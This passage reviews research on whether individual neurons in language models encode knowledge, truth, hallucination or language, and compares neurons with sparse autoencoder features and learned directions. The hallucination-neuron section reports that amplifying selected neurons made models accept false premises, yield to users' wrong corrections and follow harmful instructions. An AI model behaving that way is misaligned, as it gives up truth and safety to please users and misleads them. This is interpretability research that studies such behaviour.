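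### The same method applied to grammar

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same method to look for neurons behind grammatical agreement. They gave BERT sentences with a blank for "this" or "that" before a singular noun, or for "these" or "those" before a plural one. The method identified one neuron for the plural in all the plural word pairs they tested. It identified another for the singular in 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that", and neither neuron appeared for the opposite number.

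Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words that had not been used to find it, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can precede singular nouns ("scattered rioting") as well as plural ones ("scattered showers"). Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur with plural nouns, rather than the grammatical rule.

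The effects were also too small to change most answers. On four sets of agreement sentences, zeroing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which editing facts through knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

They also proposed two tests of whether an edit changes knowledge. If the edited model gives Rome as the capital of Canada, it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If it recommends a lawyer for a toothache, it should also recommend one for tooth pain. GPT-2 XL failed both examples after being edited with ROME, a method that changes feed-forward weights without selecting individual neurons. ROME almost always produced the intended answer to the original prompt but did much worse on both new tests.

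Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of this is a dispute about the word "knowledge". A model might have learned a fact in only one direction during training, and it would then fail the first test even without editing. Finding grammar with the same method also doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere. Dai and colleagues expected the method to work for other kinds of knowledge and presented their edits as a proof of concept. But the results do undermine the stronger claim that a handful of neurons contains a fact, because the model usually gives the same answer without them.

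Later work has kept the method but tested it more carefully. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for knowledge neurons in a model that also processes images. It measures how much of the target knowledge is lost when these neurons are suppressed and how much other knowledge remains. Suppressing neurons found by an earlier method left other knowledge almost intact but also removed less of the target knowledge. Preserving other knowledge is therefore poor evidence of specificity by itself, because suppressing neurons that do nothing would also preserve it.

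Li and colleagues used a similar filter to find their truth neurons and included random neurons as a control. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 37 truth neurons lowered accuracy on two-choice questions from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random neurons left it at 62.1%. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, zeroing 655 truth neurons lowered accuracy only from 50.8% to 49.4%, but that model was already close to chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The questions came from the benchmark used to select the neurons, but accuracy also fell on two other benchmarks, which supports a causal effect beyond the original questions. The random neurons were drawn from the whole model, so the control doesn't rule out that accuracy fell because of which layers were changed, rather than which neurons.

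### Hallucination neurons

A model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed that fewer than 0.1% of a model's hidden units can predict when this happens. They sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer.

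Gao and colleagues scored each neuron on each token by dividing the length of the vector the neuron adds to its layer's output by the length of the whole output. They averaged these scores over the words that contain the answer, and separately over the other words. They trained a lasso probe to distinguish the words of false answers from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

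To test the probe, they used new answers, including answers to questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine that doesn't exist. These are accuracies in per cent for three of their six models, first with the selected neurons and then with an equal number of random ones:

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web questions) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
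| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

Gao and colleagues write that the selected neurons did better for all models and settings, but in Llama 3.1 8B, those neurons did worse than random neurons on invented things.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, trust misleading text, give in to a user's wrong correction and follow harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons drive "over-compliance", which means satisfying requests at the expense of truth or safety. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the tendency to give in to users rose and then fell, perhaps because large factors push activations outside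 their normal range.

### A five-step check

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They proposed five checks for any claim of this kind:

1. Correlation: does each selected neuron have a correlation above 0.7 with some unselected one?
2. Stability: if one resamples the training data and repeats the search five times, how much do the selections overlap?
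3. Penalty: how many of the neurons that lasso selects also rank at the top with ridge?
4. Intervention: does changing the neurons have more effect than changing random neurons from the same layers?
5. Generality: do other datasets and models give the same neurons?

Cavus and colleagues replicated the detection result. They measured detection with AUC, which here is the chance that the probe gives a false answer a higher score than a true one, so guessing would give 0.5. In Gemma, the AUC was 0.811 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.974 on BioASQ with eight and 0.628 on NQ-Open with four. MedGemma's AUC was slightly lower on all three.

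They also claim to exceed the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison is unsound. They subtract 0.5 from their AUC and compare the result with Gao and colleagues' accuracy gap between selected and random neurons, which is a different measure with a different baseline. They also train a new probe on BioASQ, whereas Gao and colleagues tested one trained only on TriviaQA.

The first three checks gave these results for Gemma (the TriviaQA row comes from a second run, which selected ten neurons):

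| Dataset | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average IoU between resampled selections | Shared by lasso and ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons lasso selected, 19 have a close correlate among the neurons it left out, as expected if lasso picks one neuron more or less arbitrarily from a correlated group. Cavus and colleagues don't say how many randomly chosen neurons would also have a close correlate among Gemma's 348,160 neurons. If most would, the correlations are a general property of the model and not of hallucination neurons, but that wouldn't make lasso's selection any more unique.

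An IoU of 0.47 between two lists of ten means that they share about six neurons. That is far more than chance would produce, but about four in ten would change if the data were resampled. The small overlap with ridge is weaker evidence, because ridge spreads weight over correlated neurons and can rank all of them low.

The fifth check also supports the claim of detection and counts strongly against unique location. The selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. Yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so different neurons can detect the same false answers.

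### Does the causal effect exceed that of random neurons?

For the intervention check, Cavus and colleagues set the neurons to zero or doubled them, and measured the share of correct answers on 500 questions with five random seeds:

| Model and dataset | Unaltered | Zeroed | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

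On TriviaQA, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4 points. More than half of the drop therefore also occurs with random neurons, although the paper reports that they do not reproduce the effect. The remaining difference of 1.0 point is five answers in 500.

The significance tests compare zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unaltered (*p* < 0.001 for Gemma and *p* = 0.026 for MedGemma), not with zeroing random neurons. The paper also gives no spread for the random-neuron figure. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the 0.9-point fall from zeroing the selected ones. If random neurons can move accuracy that far in either direction, a difference of 1.0 point could easily be chance. The table is therefore good evidence that zeroing the selected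 neurons changes Gemma's answers, but weak evidence that they matter more than others in the same layers. A direct test would be to zero a hundred random sets and count how many lower accuracy to 0.472 or less.

Another problem is that zeroing and doubling both lowered accuracy in both models, as one would expect if any disturbance does some harm. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other abilities, so they can't rule out general damage.

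Accuracy isn't a good test of the original claim. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, and they chose the strength of the lasso penalty partly so that suppressing the neurons would preserve performance on TriviaQA, so a fall in TriviaQA accuracy is an effect they tried to avoid. Cavus and colleagues also count a refusal as a wrong answer. If zeroing the neurons made the model admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer, as the original claim predicts, their measure would show no improvement. This check therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim about over-compliance.

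### Language neurons

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced LAPE (language activation probability entropy), which You and colleagues later used as a comparison in their work on gender. For each hidden unit, LAPE first computes *p*ₖ, the share of tokens in language *k* on which the unit is positive. It divides these shares by their sum to get *p*′ₖ, and the score is the entropy

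LAPE = −Σ *p*′ₖ log *p*′ₖ

A low LAPE score means that a unit is active mostly in one or two languages. For example, a unit that is positive on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each of three other languages scores 0.40, while a unit equally active in all four scores 1.39. A unit that is positive on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.02% of tokens in each of the others would also score 0.40, although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the 1% of units with the lowest scores, but only if they were active often enough in at least one language (the threshold was 51.5% of that language's tokens in the largest model).

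In Llama 2 70B, this selected about 23,000 units for seven languages. Tang and colleagues set each language's units to zero, and GPT-4 rated the model's answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the ratings:

| Units set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
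| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The causal effect is clear here because intervening on random units barely changes the ratings. Raising a language's units to their average value for that language also increased the share of answers in the right language, from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 79% to 100% for Japanese. So a method that uses only activations can find neurons that affect the output, at least for a property as pervasive as language.

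Specificity is more limited. Zeroing the Spanish units lowered the French rating by 1.62, almost as much as zeroing the French units did (1.69). Chinese and Japanese also shared about a quarter of their units, which Tang and colleagues attributed to shared characters. When they zeroed the units for Simplified Chinese, one answer came out in Traditional characters mixed with English, so the model could evidently still produce some Chinese, though not in the usual script.

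### Language or script?

In most comparisons of this kind, language and script coincide. If Hindi is the only language in the sample written in Devanagari, a neuron that responds to Devanagari letters will look like a Hindi neuron. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They used a program to convert sentences into the Latin alphabet, keeping the words and their order, and then ran LAPE on the original and converted sentences in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

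If the units tracked the language, the native and romanised versions of a text should have produced similar lists. In Llama 3.2 1B, the IoU between the two lists was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English units was close to zero. Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet, was the only language with a clearly higher overlap. Even removing accent marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different list. The overlap between native and romanised text peaked at about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the difference extends beyond the layers that first process the letters.

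Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys the syntax but keeps the script. The lists changed much less, and for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap often exceeded 0.7. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that about 7,000 of their units were in the second layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, where a token's vector contains little information from its context, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each.

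There are reasons not to overstate the role of script. At the upper end, an IoU of 0.3 means that two lists of equal length share 46% of their units, so they are not nearly disjoint. Text romanised by a program may also look unfamiliar to a model, which could change the list for reasons unrelated to script. Verma and colleagues partly address this by showing that the separation persists in the larger models, which understand romanised text better. Script also can't explain how LAPE separates French from Indonesian, since both use the Latin alphabet. Common words and letter combinations could explain it, so "surface form" is a better description than "script".

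These overlaps show which units respond selectively, but not what the model needs to write a language. Verma and colleagues' interventions suggest that the two differ, because generation depended most on units that stayed the same when the surface form changed. Zeroing the units for native-script Hindi and testing the model on romanised Hindi would show more directly whether their effect depends on the script.

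### Whether locations survive further training

Once developers have located the parts of a model that handle a task, they often want to use that location, for example by retraining only those parts. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location stays valid during that training. They studied whole weight matrices in attention and feed-forward layers, not neurons. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and repeatedly used interchange interventions to measure how much each connection between matrices mattered.

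The important connections moved considerably, even for tasks the model had already mastered. Those involving attention moved much more than those involving feed-forward layers. In the arithmetic experiment, Chen and colleagues updated only the 800 matrices they had identified as important before training. This worked better than updating the whole model, but no better than updating 800 random matrices with the same balance of attention and feed-forward parts. Selecting the matrices from a model that had already completed the training gave a clear advantage, which supports the explanation that the important locations had changed during training.

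Locations were somewhat more useful for removing biological knowledge, which depends more on feed-forward layers. The model then got 73.6% of questions on that knowledge wrong, compared with 71.6% for random matrices. For a pattern-copying task that relies on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. Both advantages are small. The relative stability of feed-forward matrices also doesn't show that individual neurons keep their roles, since a function could move between neurons in the same layer.

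Gao and colleagues provide more direct evidence about neurons by applying probes trained on six instruction-tuned models to the versions from before that tuning. The probes detected false answers better than chance in all six, and in the Mistral models the AUC on TriviaQA exceeded 0.86. Tuning had also changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of most others. Similarly, three of the neurons that Cavus and colleagues found for TriviaQA in Gemma reappeared for BioASQ in MedGemma. Detection can therefore survive further training, at least in closely related models, but neither result shows that the neurons still have the same effect on the output.

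## Whether the individual neuron is the right unit

Better methods could fix some of the failures described so far, for example by dropping a score that ignores missed activations or adding random neurons as a control. But no method can find a single past-tense neuron if the model spreads tense over several neurons and uses each of them for other concepts too. In that case, the mistake is assuming that one neuron represents one concept, and a combination of neurons may be a better unit to interpret.

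### How well single neurons do

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, varied how many hidden units a probe could use. They tested over 100 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are the average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on new data, using the best layer for each concept and model:

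| Number of neurons | Random choice | Difference in averages | Lasso weights | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.902 |

The optimal search looks for the set of neurons that gives the best classifier, but it considers only 50 candidates and runs for at most a minute.

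One well-chosen neuron does much better than a random one, and adding seven more raises the score by only 0.06 to 0.09. The three methods stay within 0.02 of each other at every size, so a better ranking seems unlikely to raise these scores much. However, Gurnee and colleagues applied all three only to neurons they had preselected by difference in averages, which could have excluded neurons that are useful only in combination.

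The averages combine very different results for different concepts. Some individual neurons responded almost only to French text or to code written in Go. Zeroing one French neuron in the smallest model raised loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, ablating a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. By contrast, probes for false statements did poorly with few neurons and kept improving as neurons were added, reaching 90% accuracy with about 1,024.

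A high F1 can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the probe's random negative examples to lower the score.

### More concepts than neurons

According to the superposition account, many neurons respond to unrelated things because a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons, and these directions overlap. Gurnee and colleagues argue, for example, that GPT-3 probably represents more people than it has neurons, about five million.

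Two neurons can represent five concepts in this way if only one concept is present at a time. Gurnee and colleagues describe an arrangement that places the concepts at equal angles around a circle. Here is an example with two invented output coordinates, P and Q, and past-tense verbs at 45°:

| | Past-tense verbs | Chemicals | Months | Numbers | Surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.71 | −0.45 | −0.99 | −0.16 | 0.89 |
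| Q | 0.71 | 0.89 | −0.16 | −0.99 | −0.45 |
| 0.71P + 0.71Q | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

P activates strongly on past-tense verbs but more strongly on surnames, so any threshold that catches the verbs also catches the surnames. Q has the same problem with chemicals. If the five concepts are equally common and the threshold is 0.5, each neuron's IoU with past-tense verbs is 0.5. The combination in the last row exceeds 0.5 only for past-tense verbs, so its IoU is 1. A later layer can compute this combination and apply the threshold, so the model can distinguish past-tense verbs from the other concepts even though neither neuron does so alone.

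The arrangement breaks down when concepts occur together. A token that was both a chemical and a surname would give the combination a value of 0.62, and the later layer would respond as if the token were a past-tense verb. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely or never occur together, such as particular two-word phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that responded more to the phrase "social security" than to either word without the other. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other observed token combinations.

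But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Two concepts at 45° and 135° would each affect both P and Q, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. A probe that needs several neurons doesn't prove it either. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for the names of different kinds of athlete, so a probe for athletes in general would need several of them even if each had one clear meaning. One can test for this by checking whether the neurons are active on the same names. This check doesn't help with a concept such as "living female footballer", which may combine one neuron for each of its three parts.

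There is also evidence that hidden units are more than arbitrary directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best individual hidden units detected two-word phrases better than the best random combinations of units from the same layer, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had found no such advantage for BERT's output coordinates. The studies used different models and tests, but there is good reason to expect the difference, because the feed-forward network applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately. This encourages concepts to align with hidden units during training, and nothing comparable applies to output coordinates.

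### Sparse autoencoder features and learned directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions without any concept labels. It converts an activation vector *h* into a longer list *f*, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁(*h* − *b*₂) + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the distance between *h* and *ĥ* plus a penalty on the sum of *f*, so that only a few entries of *f* are above zero for any one token. Each entry, called a feature, has its own direction in *W*₂. In the two-neuron example, an ideal autoencoder would have five features, one for each concept.

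Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a known concept and learns a direction for it. If *u* is a direction of length 1, DAS changes the activations on a base input to

*h*_new = *h*_base + (*u* · *h*_source − *u* · *h*_base) *u*

This replaces the base input's value along *u* with the source's value and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. Training adjusts *u* until the swap changes the model's answer as changing the concept should. DAS can also learn several directions for one concept. Swapping a single neuron is the special case in which *u* is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others.

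The closest equivalent for neurons is a learned mask, which uses the same kind of training to decide which neurons to swap.

### RAVEL: changing one attribute and keeping the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared these units in Llama 2 7B. To test a feature that a method has identified as representing a city's continent, *RAVEL* takes the feature's value from a sentence about Tokyo and inserts it while the model processes "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

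The Cause score is the share of answers that change as they should, and the Iso score is the share of answers about other attributes that stay correct. The final score is their average. The data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. These are the scores in per cent for each method's best layer, first on entities and then on prompt templates that were not in the training data:

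| What the method swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons, trained for Cause | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons, trained for Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned directions, trained for Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned directions, trained for Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A method that swapped nothing would score about 50% (roughly 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso). The neuron masks therefore do little better than no intervention, the autoencoder features do slightly worse than no intervention, and only the learned directions score clearly above 50%.

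The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is uneven because Huang and colleagues selected the neurons with interventions but the features with a probe. Selecting with a probe can yield features that encode an attribute without affecting the answer. Huang and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder is less faithful to the model when it rebuilds the vector imperfectly.

Some failures may come from the model rather than the choice of unit. All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and its language, or its latitude and longitude. It is debatable whether country and language should be completely separated. If the model placed Paris in Japan, it might reasonably also give Japanese as the city's language.

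### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A second part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests how well methods locate a known variable. There, they made the comparison fairer by using interventions to train the same kind of mask on neurons and on features from public sparse autoencoders. These "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that passes between layers, not hidden units.

The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Each cell shows the average over layers in per cent, with the best layer in brackets:

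| Variable and model | Learned directions | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct choice, Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Position of the correct choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| A city's continent, Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| A city's continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
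| Carrying the one in addition, Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carrying the one in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The first two rows come from multiple-choice science questions, and the next two use RAVEL's cities.

All four methods ran on 16 combinations of task, variable and model in the benchmark. Averaged over layers, autoencoder features scored lower than plain neurons in all 16, by about 7 points on average. In the best layer, autoencoder features scored higher than plain neurons in three combinations, by one point each time. Learned directions scored higher than plain neurons in 15 of the 16 when averaged over layers, also by about 7 points, but in only 11 in the best layer.

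These results are good evidence that switching from neurons to autoencoder features is not an improvement in itself. They are weaker evidence against autoencoders in general, because Mueller and colleagues tested variables they had defined in advance, and one reason to use an autoencoder is to find concepts nobody thought to look for. But if autoencoder features matched the model's own units more closely than neurons do, they should help even with known concepts, and here they did not. Feldhus and Kopf cite another negative result from 2025, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

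The lead of learned directions also calls for some caution, because DAS can adjust every coordinate of each direction, while a mask only decides which existing coordinates to include. Mueller and colleagues regard DAS's success as unsurprising and treat it as a target for methods that learn features without labels. They used separate test data, so memorising the training examples can't explain the lead. The neuron scores aren't evidence that one neuron represents one concept, because a mask can select any number of neurons.

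The variable for carrying the one was difficult to locate whatever the unit. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as no better than chance, and suggest that the models may not have such a variable or may represent it in a form that none of these methods can capture. If a model adds numbers without a carry variable, no choice of unit will reveal one.

### The case for neurons

Both benchmarks tested output coordinates, which there is less reason to expect to align with concepts. The strongest case for neurons concerns hidden units. In early 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in the Transluce study *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that hidden units are "as sparse a feature basis" as sparse autoencoders. A basis is sparse if a circuit built from it needs few components to reproduce a behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, their neuron circuits were about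 as small and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. They also found groups of neurons that handle intermediate steps in questions requiring several facts.

Other work from 2026 supports this. Shilov and colleagues, whose neuron communities are another example, report that Feucht and colleagues identified 28 hidden units in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition. The model uses the same units for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons with their own gradient score, the top 40 included 61% to 93% of these units. This is useful confirmation because Feucht and colleagues had used a different method, in which they learned directions for arithmetic tasks and then selected the neurons whose outgoing vectors aligned with those directions. Their method also shows that learned directions can help researchers find neurons.

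These results support the general claim that small groups of hidden units can account for some of a model's computations, though they don't replicate Arora and colleagues' result on subject-verb agreement. They also don't show that each neuron has one meaning. If 28 neurons perform addition together, describing each one separately may still be a poor guide to what the group does.

Researchers can also change the model to make its neurons easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. The resulting circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but sparser weights make the models less capable.

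The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and gives four lines of evidence that the pruning procedure finds circuits that misrepresent how the model works. The criticism is of that procedure, not Arora and colleagues' method, but it also applies to any comparison that judges units only by how small their circuits are and how well those circuits perform the task.

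### What a different unit would repair

A better unit would help most with polysemantic neurons. In the two-neuron example, "past-tense verbs" describes P and Q poorly on their own but describes their combination perfectly. Swapping the combination would also change tense more precisely than swapping either neuron.

Using learned directions instead of neurons would only partly solve the problem of redundancy. If two neurons in one layer are exact copies, a learned direction can combine them, and swapping activations along that direction changes both. But copies can also be in different layers, like the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". A direction within one layer would miss the copies in other layers, and ablating it could have as little effect as ablating a single neuron. Autoencoder features can also duplicate each other, and lasso would then select among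 them as arbitrarily as it does among duplicate neurons.

Replacing neurons with another unit does not fix a flawed metric. Testing a description on five random excerpts would still miss rare errors, and Heap and colleagues' test with random transformers used autoencoder features rather than neurons.

Autoencoder features can also encode information that the model does not use, as Tiwari and colleagues showed by comparing a probe with gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats these features as candidates that still need causal tests.

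Training selects learned directions for their causal effect on the output, but this test can mislead. In the four-neuron network, n3 encodes the concept *c* but nothing uses it, and n4 affects the output but is always 1. Suppose the direction that weights n3 and n4 equally is given, on an input with *c*, the value it has on an input without *c*. The formula for DAS then changes both neurons from 1 to 0.5. The output drops from 1 to 0.5, halfway to the 0 it gives without *c*, although *c* doesn't reach the output through either neuron. Swapping the full values of both neurons exposes the error, because n3 becomes 0, n4 stays at 1 and the output doesn't change.
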